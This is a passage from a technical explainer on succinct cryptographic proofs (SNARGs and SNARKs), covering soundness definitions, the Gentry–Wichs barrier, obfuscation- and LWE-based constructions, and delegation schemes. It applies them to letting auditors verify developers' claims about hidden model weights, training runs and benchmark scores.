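The same gap weakens claims that are meant to be about one model. "Some weights with this digest came from the stated training run" and "some weights with this digest score 90 percent" can both be true even if the weights from the training run are not the ones that score 90 percent. A provider could later prove that each answer to a user came from "some weights with this digest", but that may be true of almost any answer the provider chooses to give.

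Knowledge soundness closes the gap by requiring that the prover know a witness. Since nobody can look inside a prover's head, the definition uses an *extractor*, a procedure that recovers the witness from the prover's own program. In its adaptive form, knowledge soundness requires that for every feasible prover P there be a feasible extractor E such that

Pr[ Verify(crs, x, π) = 1 and (x, w) is not in R ] ≤ negl(λ),

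where crs ← Setup(1^λ), (x, π) ← P(crs), and w is the output of E when it receives the CRS and the random choices that P made.

In other words, whenever P produces an accepted proof, E almost always produces a witness for the same statement. Whoever ran P could also have run E, and in that sense knew the witness. This rules out the developer who published random bits, because an accepted proof would give that developer a way to compute weights that match the digest and score 90 percent. The definition also implies adaptive soundness, because a false statement has no witness and E would therefore fail on every accepted proof of one.

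With knowledge soundness, binding ensures that two proofs for the same commitment are about the same model. Suppose a developer gives one proof about training and another about a score, both for the same commitment. The extractor recovers weights from each proof. If the two sets of weights differed, the developer could have found two openings of the commitment. For a hash-based commitment, that would mean finding a collision, which is infeasible if the hash function is collision resistant.

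The extractor needs access to the prover's program, but an auditor acting as verifier sees only the finished proof. No auditor runs the extractor, so the developer's weights stay secret.

Mathialagan and colleagues use a different form of the definition, with a single extractor for all provers. The extractor runs the prover's program on many CRSs without reading the program, and may use secret information about how the CRSs were generated. This is called *black-box* extraction. Their definition is also non-adaptive, meaning that the prover must name x before it sees the CRS. They cite earlier results that rule out such extractors for NP as a whole, and rule out the adaptive version for essentially any non-trivial problem, unless the scheme relies on an idealised hash function.

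They therefore build their SNARK for a smaller class called UP, in which every true statement has exactly one witness. An example is "This number is the product of two distinct primes." A claim about the digest of a model's weights does not qualify, because many different sets of weights share each digest. Developers who want succinct proofs about hidden weights have to use schemes that rest on idealised hash functions or on *knowledge assumptions*, which postulate that anyone who outputs a certain kind of value must know how it was produced.

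### When the verifier holds a secret key

In all the schemes so far, anyone with the CRS can run Verify, a property called *public verification*. In a *designated-verifier* scheme, Setup also outputs a secret key τ, and the verifier runs Verify(τ, x, π), so only the holder of τ can check a proof. Designated verification is a weaker goal and usually easier to achieve.

Such a key strengthens Freivalds' check. If the auditor draws t and keeps it secret, the developer can no longer compute which changes will cancel and can only attempt the forgery above by guessing.

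The drawback is that the auditor's verdict may not convince anyone else. In a designated-verifier scheme that Mathialagan and colleagues describe, the valid proof of x is the value f(k, x) of a function with a secret key k. The CRS contains a scrambled program that outputs this value to anyone who supplies a witness. The auditor, as verifier, holds k and checks a proof by computing f(k, x) itself, so it could also produce a valid proof of a false x. If the auditor published k so that others could check an old proof, they could not tell whether the developer or the auditor had made it. This could be acceptable to a regulator that only needs to convince itself, but not to a developer who wants to convince the public.

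Reusing the auditor's key creates another difficulty. *Reusable designated verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (2022) distinguishes one-time designated-verifier zero-knowledge proof schemes from reusable ones. According to the paper, the main difficulty in building a reusable scheme is keeping it sound when a malicious prover learns which of its proofs the verifier accepted.

A simplified scheme illustrates how much a verdict can reveal. A proof consists of 128 pairs of sealed boxes, and the auditor's key is a list of 128 secret bits, each of which determines whether the auditor opens the left or the right box of a pair. A developer can fill every box correctly if the statement is true, but only one box in each pair if it is false. To pass with a false statement, the developer would have to guess all 128 bits, which has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

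The developer can learn the bits from true statements instead. It prepares an honest proof but spoils the left box of the first pair. The auditor accepts if it opened the right box and rejects if it opened the left one, so the developer learns the first bit. After 128 proofs like this, the developer knows the whole key and can prove any false statement.

*Reusable soundness* rules this out. Mathialagan and colleagues define it as soundness that holds even if the prover, before attempting a forgery, can submit as many statements and proofs to Verify as it can in feasible time and see each result. Freivalds' check with a secret t meets this definition if p is large. Each false claim the developer tries can rule out at most one value of t, so q attempts succeed with probability at most q/p. With p = 97, as in a toy example, the developer could try all 97 values.

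For the scheme with the boxes, a standard remedy is to derive new secret bits for each statement. The developer can still learn the bits for a true statement by spoiling boxes, but those bits are useless for any other statement. To learn the bits for a false statement, it would first have to get a proof of that statement accepted, which is as hard as before.

An auditor could also discard its key after the first rejection. Accepted proofs also leak bits of the key, but the developer would need to be lucky every time to avoid a rejection. However, the auditor would need new parameters whenever a developer submitted a faulty proof, whether by accident or on purpose.

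An auditor can't realistically keep its verdicts secret. A developer expects to learn whether it passed, and if it has to submit a second proof, it knows that the first one failed. A designated-verifier scheme for audits therefore needs reusable soundness. This problem doesn't arise in a publicly verifiable scheme, where the developer can already learn every verdict by running Verify on its own proofs.

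### Drawing a new CRS for every claim

If the problem is that the CRS is older than the claim, an auditor could reverse the order. The developer first fixes its claim, including the commitment to the weights and the reported score. The auditor then runs Setup and sends a new CRS, and the developer produces the proof. This is the non-adaptive game, so non-adaptive soundness is enough. For the matrix check, the auditor would wait for C before drawing t, and C′ would pass with probability 1/p. This approach can be reasonable for an auditor who wants to convince only itself.

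It does make the procedure interactive, because the developer has to send its claim and wait for the CRS before beginning the proof. If the developer finds a mistake in the reported score, the corrected score is a new claim and needs another CRS, because the old one is public and the developer could have chosen the correction to suit it.

Setup must also be repeated for every claim. In Waters and Wu's scheme, the CRS is large and grows with the circuit that checks the claim. For a claim about a whole training run, that circuit contains every step of the run, so the auditor could do more work to prepare a single check than the developer did to train the model. With a long-lived CRS, all users share this work. Some other schemes have a short CRS, which makes repeating Setup less of an obstacle.

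The greater loss is that the proof no longer convinces outsiders. Suppose a newspaper receives the claim, the CRS and the proof a year later. All three look the same whether the auditor drew the CRS after the claim or showed it to the developer the day before. In the matrix example, the newspaper would see C′, the vector (1, 10) and a check that passes. It has to trust that the auditor kept to the right order, and the developer may well be paying that auditor. Each additional auditor who doesn't trust the others would have to draw its own CRS and ask for a new proof, which would require the full proving computation again.

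A public record can replace some of this trust. The developer could post its claim in a log with reliable timestamps, and everyone could derive the CRS from random numbers that a public beacon releases afterwards. Outsiders could then check for themselves that the claim came before the CRS, if they trust both the log and the beacon. This works only for schemes whose CRS consists of plain random numbers. If Setup has to use secret values and then destroy them, a public beacon cannot supply the CRS, because everyone could compute those values.

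## Adaptive soundness from stated assumptions

A long-lived CRS is safe for audits only if studying it doesn't help a developer prove a false claim. Nobody knows how to prove this outright for a succinct scheme covering all of NP. Cryptographers instead prove it by assuming that some other problem is hard, so an auditor who relies on the proof also relies on that assumption. The first such proof for all of NP based on the kind of assumption cryptographers prefer appeared in 2024.

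### Assumptions that someone could refute

Lipmaa and Pavlyk's *Gentry-Wichs Is Tight* calls an assumption *falsifiable* if a challenger can efficiently decide whether an adversary broke it. One example is the assumption that factoring is hard. The challenger multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product, and an adversary wins by returning the primes. The challenger can check the answer with one multiplication, so anyone with a fast factoring method could demonstrate it.

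Knowledge assumptions have no such game. Under a knowledge assumption, every program that outputs a certain kind of value has an extractor that recovers how the program made it. To refute the assumption, a critic would have to present a program and show that no extractor works for it, but a challenger cannot test every possible extractor.

A security proof from a falsifiable assumption is usually a *reduction*, an algorithm R that wins the assumption's game when given access to a prover that breaks the scheme. R builds a CRS, gives it to the prover, and uses the forged proof to win. The reduction is *black-box* if R only gives the prover inputs and reads its outputs. Such a reduction has to work with every successful prover, including one that needs unlimited time. *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting guarantee "win-win",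 meaning that either the scheme is secure or its attackers have solved a problem that people had good reason to think was hard.

### The Gentry–Wichs theorem

In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can show that a SNARG for hard problems is adaptively sound. A problem is hard in this sense if nobody can feasibly tell its true statements from its false ones.

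For example, take a generator G that stretches a 500-bit seed into 1,000 bits that look random. A statement is a 1,000-bit string x, and it is true if x = G(s) for some seed s. At most 2^500 of the 2^1000 strings are true, so a random string is almost certainly false, but it looks the same as a true one. Suppose a reduction R exists for a SNARG that covers these statements.

1. Imagine a cheating prover with unlimited time. It picks a random string x̄ and searches for a fake proof π̄ such that the pair (x̄, π̄) looks just like a true statement with its honest proof.
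2. R is black-box, so it must also work with this prover. With the prover's help, it wins the assumption's game.
3. Replace the prover with an efficient stand-in that picks a seed s, computes x = G(s) and makes an honest proof. R runs in feasible time and can't notice the difference, so it still wins.
4. R and the stand-in together are an efficient program that wins the game without any forged proof. The assumption was therefore false from the start.

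Step 1 of the argument needs suitable fake proofs to exist. If they don't, then for every way of making fakes, some efficient test gives the fake pairs a higher average score than the honest pairs, by at least a margin ε. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single random mixture of tests then works against every way of making fakes. Smith (2025) checks in *Von Neumann’s Minimax Theorem in the Gentry Wichs Separation* that the theorem's conditions hold here.

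Let a be the average score that this mixture gives honest pairs. We can classify a string x by trying it with every possible proof and taking the lowest score. For true strings this score averages at most a, because the honest proof is one of the candidates. For false strings it averages at least a + ε. The test therefore tells the two kinds apart in about 2^ℓ trials, where ℓ is the length of a proof in bits. If ℓ is 100, that is 2^100 trials, while trying every seed takes 2^500. If we assume that telling the strings apart takes much more than 2^100 steps, the test contradicts that assumption, so suitable fakes must exist. The theorem applies only to short proofs because 600-bit proofs, for example, would require more trials than trying every seed, and there would be no contradiction.

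Lipmaa and Pavlyk list what is possible when each premise is dropped. Long proofs for all of NP can be adaptively sound under falsifiable assumptions, and so can short proofs for problems that are not hard. Short proofs for hard problems can be built from non-falsifiable assumptions. Their own scheme gives up adaptive soundness, and its security proof relies on the reduction knowing the claim before it creates the CRS. If a claim about a list of equations is false, at least one equation fails. The reduction guesses which one and hides its number in the CRS, which later lets it check that equation. For the small training run earlier, which has eight equations, it would guess right at least one time in eight. But a prover that sees the CRS first could choose a false claim for which the guessed equation holds. The scheme also needs a new assumption. Waters and Wu, writing later, still name a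 2014 scheme by Amit Sahai and Brent Waters as the only earlier SNARG for all of NP that avoids non-falsifiable assumptions.

The theorem leaves open several ways to prove adaptive soundness. A reduction with enough time to tell true statements from false ones would detect the substitution in step 3. A reduction that uses the prover's code doesn't have to work with an imaginary prover that has unlimited time. The theorem also does not cover knowledge assumptions. A long CRS alone does not avoid the theorem, since Mathialagan and colleagues cite a 2023 result that extends it to long CRSs. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) shows that, for restricted types of black-box reduction, even non-adaptive soundness faces barriers if the CRS is shorter than the witness.

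### The cost of guessing the claim

The reduction for a non-adaptive scheme takes the false statement as input before it builds the CRS. In the adaptive game, the reduction could guess the statement. A random guess of an n-bit statement is right with probability 2^−n, so even with a prover that always succeeds, the reduction succeeds with probability only 2^−n. This contradicts the assumption only if the assumption rules out success with a probability that small. *Complexity leveraging* means making this stronger assumption and enlarging the keys until it is plausible.

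Waters and Wu express the stronger assumption as *sub-exponential hardness*: a feasible adversary breaks the primitive with probability at most 2^(−λ^c), for some constant c between 0 and 1. To bring this bound below 2^−n, the security level λ must exceed n^(1/c). A test set of 1,000 questions of 125 bytes each makes a statement of n = 1,000,000 bits. λ is commonly 128, but here it must exceed a million if c is close to 1, and 10^12 if c is ½.

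If this larger λ also determines the proof's length, the scheme is no longer succinct, because the proof becomes at least about as long as the statement, here a million bits (125 kB). With c = ½, a proof of λ bits would be 125 GB.

### Hashing the claim first

One could try to shorten the statement instead. The developer hashes the million-bit claim x to a 256-bit digest h and proves the statement "there is a true claim with digest h." The auditor, who has x, computes h and checks the proof. The reduction then has to guess only 256 bits, so a proof of a few hundred bits could be enough.

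This fails because many claims share each digest, just as many models share a short commitment. Even if only one claim in 2^1000 is true, about 2^998,744 true claims have the same digest as the developer's false claim. The new statement is then true, so a proof of it would not violate soundness.

Knowledge soundness would also close this gap. The extractor would recover a true claim with the same digest as x, so the developer would have found a collision. Hashing shortens the claim but requires knowledge soundness, which is the hardest property to get from falsifiable assumptions.

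### The Sahai–Waters scheme

Sahai and Waters's scheme from 2014 is only non-adaptively sound, but most of the later schemes build on it. It uses three tools.

A *one-way function* f is easy to compute and hard to invert. An example is f(z) = 2^z modulo a prime. Finding z from f(z) is called the discrete logarithm problem. Modulo 23, f(7) = 128 ≡ 13, and anyone can recover 7 from 13 by trying every exponent, but nobody knows a feasible method for a suitable prime with thousands of bits.

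A *puncturable pseudorandom function* F(k, x) produces values that look random to anyone without the key k. The owner of k can make a punctured key for one input x\*. Someone with the punctured key can compute F at every other input, but F(k, x\*) still looks random to them. A standard construction uses a binary tree of random-looking seeds. The key k is the seed at the root, each seed generates the two below it, and the values of F are at the leaves. With three-bit inputs, the key punctured at 010 consists of the seeds at nodes 1, 00 and 011. These seeds generate every leaf except 010, which still looks random.

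*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, scrambles programs. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. A security proof can therefore swap one such program for the other without the prover noticing. The definition doesn't guarantee that a scrambled program hides any particular secret.

In the version that Waters and Wu describe, Setup draws a key k and publishes two scrambled programs as the CRS. Both contain k.

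- Prove(x, w): if w is a valid witness for x, output π = F(k, x). Otherwise, output nothing.
- GenInst(x): output the challenge f(F(k, x)).

To verify a proof, the auditor runs GenInst(x) and checks that f(π) equals the challenge. If F(k, x) = 7 in the toy numbers above, the developer gets the proof 7. The auditor gets the challenge 13 and checks that 2^7 = 13. A developer without a witness also sees the challenge, but would have to invert f to find the proof. The proof is a single value of F, so its length does not depend on the size of the training run.

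The security proof starts with the prover naming a false statement x\*.

1. Replace k in both programs with the key punctured at x\*, and write the finished challenge f(F(k, x\*)) into GenInst. This doesn't change what the programs do, because x\* has no witness and Prove never needs F(k, x\*). Because of iO, the prover cannot notice the swap.
2. Replace F(k, x\*) with a fresh random value y, so that GenInst(x\*) outputs f(y). The prover cannot notice this either, because F(k, x\*) looks random even to someone who holds the punctured key.
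3. The prover can now prove x\* only by finding a value that f maps to f(y). It would have to invert f on a random challenge, which is infeasible by assumption.

In the adaptive game, the prover names x\* only after receiving both programs, so the challenger doesn't know where to puncture the key. If it guesses, it needs a one-way function f that is hard to invert even with probability 2^−n. The proof is the input to f, so it must be at least n bits long.

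### Two challenges per statement

Waters and Wu avoid guessing by planting a challenge at every statement, so that a forged proof of any false statement inverts f. Wu explains the construction through two attempts that fail. In the first, GenInst outputs the same challenge for every statement, which a prover would notice because the real program outputs a different challenge for each one. In the second, GenInst turns one challenge into a different-looking one for each statement. The prover would not notice, but nobody would know the solutions, so Prove could no longer prove true statements.

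They therefore give each statement two challenges, and the honest prover solves only one of them. Setup draws three keys, k₀, k₁ and k_sel. The key k_sel determines a secret *selector bit* b_x = F(k_sel, x) for each statement x.

- Prove(x, w): if w is a valid witness for x, output π = (b_x, F(k_b, x)), where b is b_x. Otherwise, output nothing.
- GenInst(x): output both challenges, f(F(k₀, x)) and f(F(k₁, x)).

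The auditor accepts π = (b, y) if y solves challenge b, whether b is 0 or 1. Each false statement has one challenge, out of two, that Prove would never solve, and the prover must not be able to tell which one it is.

Waters and Wu prove adaptive soundness in three steps.

**Ignoring half of the forgeries.** Count a forgery (b, y) only if b differs from the selector bit. For a false statement, Prove outputs nothing, so the prover can't predict the bit and picks the other value about half the time. To make this exact, the security proof goes through the statements one at a time. For each statement i,

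Pr[ forgery of i that counts ] ≥ ½ · Pr[ forgery of i ] − 2^−n · negl(λ).

Adding this up over all 2^n statements shows that the prover's overall chance falls by at most about half. The sum of the error terms is negligible only if each is below 2^−n, so iO and F need sub-exponential hardness.

**Planting one challenge everywhere.** We take a single challenge for f whose solution is unknown, and in each pair we replace the challenge that Prove never solves with a disguised copy of it. For f(z) = 2^z, we disguise the challenge by multiplying it by 2^r for a random r. In the toy example, with challenge 13 and r = 6, the disguised challenge is 13 · 2^6 = 4 modulo 23. A prover who solves it finds the exponent 2, since 2² = 4. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 exponents, so subtracting r gives 2 − 6 = −4 = 7 modulo 11, which solves the original challenge. Waters and Wu call an f whose challenges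 can be disguised this way *rerandomisable*.

This step also goes through all 2^n statements, but it doesn't require f to be harder to invert. For discrete logarithms, a disguised challenge has exactly the same distribution as a fresh one, so the swap adds no error from f.

Any forgery that counts now solves a disguised challenge, and removing the disguise solves the original challenge, which inverts f. Only this step relies on f being hard to invert, and it happens only once, so ordinary hardness is enough.

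The proof therefore stays short. In a standard 256-bit elliptic-curve group, it would consist of one selector bit and one 256-bit exponent, or 257 bits, even for a million-bit statement. Only iO and F need larger keys, and those keys are inside the programs in the CRS.

The Gentry–Wichs theorem doesn't rule this out, because the full reduction runs long enough to decide which statements are true. Known reductions from iO to falsifiable assumptions take time exponential in the length of the scrambled program's input. Here that input contains both x and w, so trying every witness would take no longer than the reduction.

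The drawback is a very large λ in the CRS. Suppose the witness contains the weights of the earlier thousand-weight network, which have 2^8000 possible settings. Wu's condition for λ assumes that the underlying problems resist attacks running in time 2^(λ^ε). If ε = ½, λ must exceed 8,000², or 64 million, to resist an attack that tries every setting.

### Removing the extra assumptions

The original scheme needs iO, a sub-exponentially hard one-way function, and the hardness of either discrete logarithms or factoring. In 2024, Waters and Mark Zhandry removed the last assumption by replacing the rerandomisable function with a *lossy* function, which can be built from learning with errors instead. A lossy function has a one-to-one mode and a mode that maps many inputs to the same output, and there is no feasible way to tell the modes apart.

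Waters and Wu's *A Pure Indistinguishability Obfuscation Approach to Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP* assumes only iO and an ordinary one-way function, both with sub-exponential hardness. The scheme keeps the two possible proofs for each statement, but a single scrambled program now does the whole check, accepting (b, y) if y = F(k_b, x). The scheme no longer uses f.

Only the security proof uses f. Prove never outputs the second value F(k_b, x) for a statement, so the security proof can XOR it (combine it bit by bit) with a fixed secret string y\*. The prover won't notice, since a random-looking value XORed with a fixed string still looks random. If F(k_b, x) is 0110 and y\* is 1011, the program now accepts 1101. Anyone who forges this value and knows the keys can XOR it with 0110 to recover 1011. The security proof uses the same y\* for the second proof of every statement, so a counted forgery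 for any statement reveals y\*. The last step replaces y\* in the program with f(y\*), where f is one-to-one, and a forger then has to invert f.

One-to-one functions usually come from problems with more algebraic structure, such as discrete logarithms. But no real user ever computes f, so choosing a suitable challenge can take an infeasible amount of time. This lets Waters and Wu build f from any one-way function by adding a hash that separates inputs with the same output.

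### The cost of obfuscation

All of these schemes still depend on iO, whose constructions Mathialagan and colleagues call complex and inefficient. Jin and colleagues note that the only known way to base iO on falsifiable assumptions combines three specific assumptions, and that a quantum computer would undermine this basis. Hopkins, Jain and Lin, in *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO*, studied four alternative proposals based on noisy linear equations and used counterexamples to show that assumptions behind two of them are false as stated.

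Whoever runs Setup can also forge proofs by keeping k₀ and computing F(k₀, x) for a false claim.

The theorems give the size of the CRS as an unspecified polynomial in λ and the size of the circuit, so an auditor can't use them to work out how many bytes to expect for a particular model. According to Mathialagan and colleagues, deployed SNARKs come from a different line of work, which relies on idealised hash functions or knowledge assumptions.

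A developer with many claims can at least avoid a larger CRS. In *Batching Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP*, Devadas, Waters and Wu combine proofs of up to 2^λ statements into one short proof, using a CRS that depends on the circuit for a single statement. One of their two methods relies on exponents adding when powers are multiplied. In the toy example, proofs 7 and 2 for the challenges 13 and 4 combine into 9, and 2^9 = 13 · 4 = 6 modulo 23. The auditor also needs the selector bit of every statement, and listing them would take one bit per statement, so most of their construction deals with avoiding that list.

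Treating each update of a training run as one statement in such a batch, so that the CRS only has to cover one update, doesn't work if each statement refers to the hidden weights by a short digest. This is because "some weights with the first digest lead to weights with the second" is true for practically any two digests.

### Schemes from noisy linear equations

*Learning with errors*, or LWE, is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from linear equations with small errors. Take the secret (3, 5) modulo 97 and two equations:

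- 10 · 3 + 20 · 5 = 33, published with an error of +1 as 34
- 7 · 3 + 11 · 5 = 76, published with an error of −1 as 75

Someone who ignores the errors and solves the published equations gets (44, 67), which is far from the secret. One can try all possible errors when there are two unknowns, but nobody knows a feasible method for hundreds of unknowns, even with a quantum computer.

LWE alone isn't known to give a SNARG for all of NP. Several recent schemes therefore add *evasive LWE*, a newer assumption that Mathialagan and colleagues describe as a bridge between LWE and iO. Here, the attacker also receives short solutions to related equations, which it can combine with the noisy values to compute further noisy values. Roughly, the assumption is that if all of those values look random, the short solutions give the attacker no other advantage. In its general form, evasive LWE doesn't appear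 to be falsifiable, though Mathialagan and colleagues think it plausible that someone will one day derive it from a falsifiable assumption.

They use it to replace iO with a weaker form of scrambling, which only has to work for functions whose complete table of outputs looks random. Their scheme therefore covers only UP, the class in which every true statement has exactly one witness. The scrambled program outputs F(k, x) for a valid witness. If x had two witnesses, the same value would appear twice in the table, so the table would no longer look random.

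Their scheme is adaptively sound with a proof only slightly longer than λ bits, but the auditor needs a secret key. They also show that in this setting the original Sahai–Waters scheme is adaptively sound for all of NP, if its components are sub-exponentially hard. The auditor holds k and accepts only if π = F(k, x), so it doesn't need f. For each false statement, F(k, x) looks like a random λ-bit string to the prover, so a guess succeeds with probability 2^−λ whichever statement the prover picks. In the public scheme, a prover can test guesses against f on its own computer.

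Jin and colleagues then remove the verifier's secret key. They can make any designated-verifier SNARG publicly verifiable if there is a short formal derivation showing that it accepts every honest proof. The derivation must be in *Extended Frege*, a system of propositional logic that allows abbreviations for long formulas. They expect most schemes that never reject an honest proof to have such a derivation, because the argument usually needs only simple arithmetic, but each scheme must be checked separately. For UP, this gives a publicly verifiable SNARG with adaptive soundness, assuming evasive LWE and sub-exponentially hard LWE.

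| Adaptively sound scheme | Main assumptions | Claims | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters and Wu, 2024 | iO, plus discrete logarithms or factoring | NP | Anyone |
| Waters and Zhandry, 2024 | iO, plus lossy functions (for example from LWE) | NP | Anyone |
| Waters and Wu, 2025 | iO and one-way functions | NP | Anyone |
| Sahai–Waters, as analysed by Mathialagan and colleagues | iO and one-way functions | NP | Holder of the key |
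| Mathialagan and colleagues, 2024 | LWE and evasive LWE | UP | Holder of the key |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | LWE and evasive LWE | UP | Anyone |

Jin and colleagues also have a scheme for all of NP from LWE and evasive LWE, but with only non-adaptive soundness. Its CRS is *transparent*, meaning it consists of random bits and a hash of them, so nobody has to keep or destroy a secret. A public beacon could therefore supply the CRS after a developer posts its claim, and non-adaptive soundness is enough in that order. However, the CRS grows with both the statement and the witness, which for a training claim includes the weights and the data, so the beacon would have to supply a very long string.

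### Unique witnesses for claims about models

The schemes for UP would cover a claim about a model if only one set of hidden values made it true. This condition fails because the commitment is short, so many different combinations of weights and salts can open it. The computation adds no further ambiguity, since the starting weights and the data determine everything else.

A *perfectly binding* commitment can be opened in only one way, even by someone with unlimited time. Different weights therefore need different commitments, so the commitment must be at least as long as the weights. For a billion 16-bit weights, this is 2 GB. A process claim must also fix the training data, which adds 2 TB for a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at two bytes each. The commitment must also determine the salt, which is part of the witness.

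An encryption of the weights can serve as such a commitment. The developer would have to publish it, and anyone could keep a copy and try to decrypt it if the encryption scheme later turned out to be weak. The proof would stay short, but the auditor would have to read all 2 GB of the encryption to check the proof.

In return, plain soundness would become useful for claims about hidden weights. The claim "the weights in this commitment score 90 percent" would refer to one set of weights and would be false if they scored less. The auditor would no longer need an extractor to link a proof about training to a proof about a score. This would also work with Waters and Wu's schemes for NP, but a 2 GB commitment makes the statement 16 billion bits long, so iO would have to be secure with errors below 2^(−16 billion).

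### Unique proofs and a new candidate

Waters and Wu's schemes accept two proofs of a statement even when it has only one witness, and their security argument depends on the second proof. In *Unique SNARGs with Adaptive Security*, Freitag and Wichs (2026) asked whether a scheme could instead accept at most one proof of each statement. They found that no black-box reduction can establish adaptive soundness for such a scheme if the scheme also accepts every honest proof. This holds even with sub-exponentially hard falsifiable assumptions and a CRS of any length, the combination that lets Waters and Wu avoid the 2011 theorem.

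The barrier no longer applies if an honest proof may fail with negligible probability. Allowing this, Freitag and Wichs use iO and one-way functions to construct a scheme with unique proofs. An honest developer would practically never experience such a failure, so an audit gains too little from perfect completeness to justify the theoretical barrier that comes with it. Auditors also have little need for unique proofs, since a second valid proof of a true claim does no harm.

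*SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses another approach that the Gentry–Wichs theorem does not rule out, a non-black-box security argument. Its candidate SNARG covers all of NP and needs neither iO nor evasive LWE. It relies on LWE, or another standard assumption, together with a mathematical conjecture about polynomials.

The conjecture concerns *Nullstellensatz proofs*, which show that one polynomial is a combination of others. For instance, the equations x − 1 = 0, y − 1 = 0 and xy = 0 have no common solution, and a proof of this writes 1 as a combination of their left-hand sides:

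1 = xy − y(x − 1) − (y − 1).

If all three left-hand sides were zero, 1 would be zero too. The multipliers here are 1, −y and −1, and the absolute values of their coefficients sum to 3. The conjecture is that, for one family of polynomials, proofs of this kind exist with a sum below a certain bound. Mathematicians might be able to prove the conjecture because, unlike the hardness of factoring or LWE, it involves no claim about what computers cannot do.

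Even if the conjecture is true, the candidate has only non-adaptive soundness.

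## Training as a public deterministic computation

If the data, seed and code are public, they determine the final weights, and anyone with enough hardware could test a claim about those weights by repeating the run. Such a claim has no hidden witness, which is what makes the schemes for NP need obfuscation or other strong assumptions. The Gentry–Wichs theorem does not apply either, because it concerns claims that nobody can feasibly decide. For claims about a public run, LWE alone gives short proofs that are sound even against a developer who has studied the CRS.

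P is the class of problems that a deterministic program can decide in polynomial time. Cryptographers also call a SNARG for P a *delegation scheme*, because a client can use one to hand a long computation to a server it doesn't trust.

A claim can be in P even if the developer doesn't publish the weights, for example "This code, run on this data with this seed, produces a model that scores 90 percent on this test." Anyone who reruns the training gets the weights, so only the amount of computation required keeps them secret. If the claim also contains a salted commitment to the weights, the secret salt is a witness, and rerunning the public computation is no longer enough to check the claim.

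### Proving all steps together

In 2021, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin built the first delegation scheme for all of P from LWE. *Correlation Intractability and SNARGs from Sub-exponential DDH*, by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, explains the method and adapts it to the sub-exponential DDH assumption.

The scheme treats the computer as a machine with a large memory and a small internal state. In each step, the machine reads one memory location, writes one, and updates its internal state. The memory and the internal state together are its *configuration*. The prover then works as follows:

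1. It keeps a Merkle tree over the memory and updates it after every step. The digest hᵢ consists of the root and the internal state after step i.
2. For each step, it records the value read and the Merkle openings for the read and the write. With these, a small circuit can check that hᵢ follows from hᵢ₋₁.
3. It puts all these records into one short commitment.
4. It proves that the committed records pass the check at every one of the T steps.

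The auditor must also check that the first and last digests match the claim. For a memory with 10^13 locations, one Merkle opening contains 44 hashes, so the two openings for a step take about 2.8 kB with SHA-256.

The proof in line 4 is a *batch argument*, which proves k NP statements together. Its length is polynomial in λ, log k and the length m of one witness. For a single statement this saves no length, because the proof can be longer than the witness. The saving is greatest for a computation like a training run, which has an enormous number of steps with small witnesses.

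To build one, the prover first rewrites each witness as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a longer string that a verifier can check by reading only a few positions. It arranges the k strings as the rows of a table and commits to each column. A hash of these commitments selects the columns to read. For each row, the claim that the selected entries pass the check is again a statement with a short witness. The prover joins these statements in pairs, which halves their number, and repeats the procedure until it can send the remaining witness directly. For 10^25 steps, this takes 84 rounds.

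The complete proof has length poly(log T, |C|, λ), where |C| is the size of the circuit that checks one step. Doubling the length of the run adds only one round. The scheme uses single machine steps because |C| is then polynomial in λ, and the proof, the CRS and the verifier's running time are all poly(log T, λ). If a step were a whole training update, |C| would include every operation on the model's weights, and the proof would grow with the model.

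Paneth and Pass (2023), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation via Rate-1 Batch Arguments*, note that in earlier schemes based on standard assumptions, the prover's time and memory both grow polynomially with the length of the run, even if the run itself needs little memory. Storing one bit for each of 10^25 steps would take more than a trillion terabytes.

### A commitment with one readable position

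A short commitment generally does not determine the entries of a long list, but the security proof depends on recovering at least one of them. With a *somewhere-extractable* commitment, setup can secretly choose a position and keep a key that recovers the entry there from the commitment. The public parameters look the same whichever position is chosen.

Choudhuri and colleagues build one from powers of a number, which we can try with the powers of 2 modulo 23. For a list of three bits, Setup publishes two rows:

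- (4, 9, 13)
- (3, 12, 18)

To commit to a list of bits, the developer takes each row and multiplies the numbers at the positions where the list has a 1. The list 0, 1, 1 gives 9 · 13 = 2 and 12 · 18 = 9, so the commitment is (2, 9). The list 1, 0, 1 gives (6, 8).

Setup made the second row by raising each number in the first to the secret power 4 and then doubling the middle result. Anyone who knows this procedure can read the middle bit from the commitment. For the commitment (6, 8), 6^4 = 8, so the doubled entry did not contribute and the bit is 0. For (2, 9), 2^4 = 16, which must be doubled to give 9, so the bit is 1. A commitment to a list of a million bits would still be two numbers.

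If the *decisional Diffie–Hellman* (DDH) assumption holds and the numbers are large enough, nobody can feasibly find the doubled entry without the secret. The LWE version uses encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Setup encrypts the chosen position, and the commitment then contains an encryption of the entry at that position.

In normal use, Setup discards any such key. Only the security proof uses it.

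### From a false weight back to the first bad step

The one-weight model from earlier started at weight 0, and its two updates changed the weight to 3 and then to 96. Here each update is one step, and the weight stands for the whole configuration. A developer who claims a final weight of 50 could commit to the weights 0, 3, 50, which makes the second step false, or 0, 83, 50, which makes the first step false. Both lists start with a true weight and end with a false one, so some step in each must lead from a true weight to a false one.

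The reduction is not given the index of that step, and the developer may choose the step after studying the CRS. Suppose the developer gets a false claim accepted with probability ε. For each i, let pᵢ be the probability that the auditor accepts the false claim and that the entry at position i, read with the secret key, is the true weight after i steps. The reduction can check whether the entry is the true weight by running the training itself.

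The first weight has to match the claim's starting point, so p₀ = ε. The last one is the false weight in the claim, so p_T = 0. Since the probability falls from ε to 0 over T steps, there must be a step i with

pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ ≥ ε/T.

For example, a developer who picks one of the two false lists above by coin toss, and always gets it accepted, has p₀ = 1, p₁ = ½ and p₂ = 0.

Setup now makes positions i − 1 and i both readable. The commitment is *no-signalling*, so making one position readable does not noticeably change the value read with the key at another. The reduction therefore finds a true weight at i − 1 and a false one at i with probability at least about ε/T.

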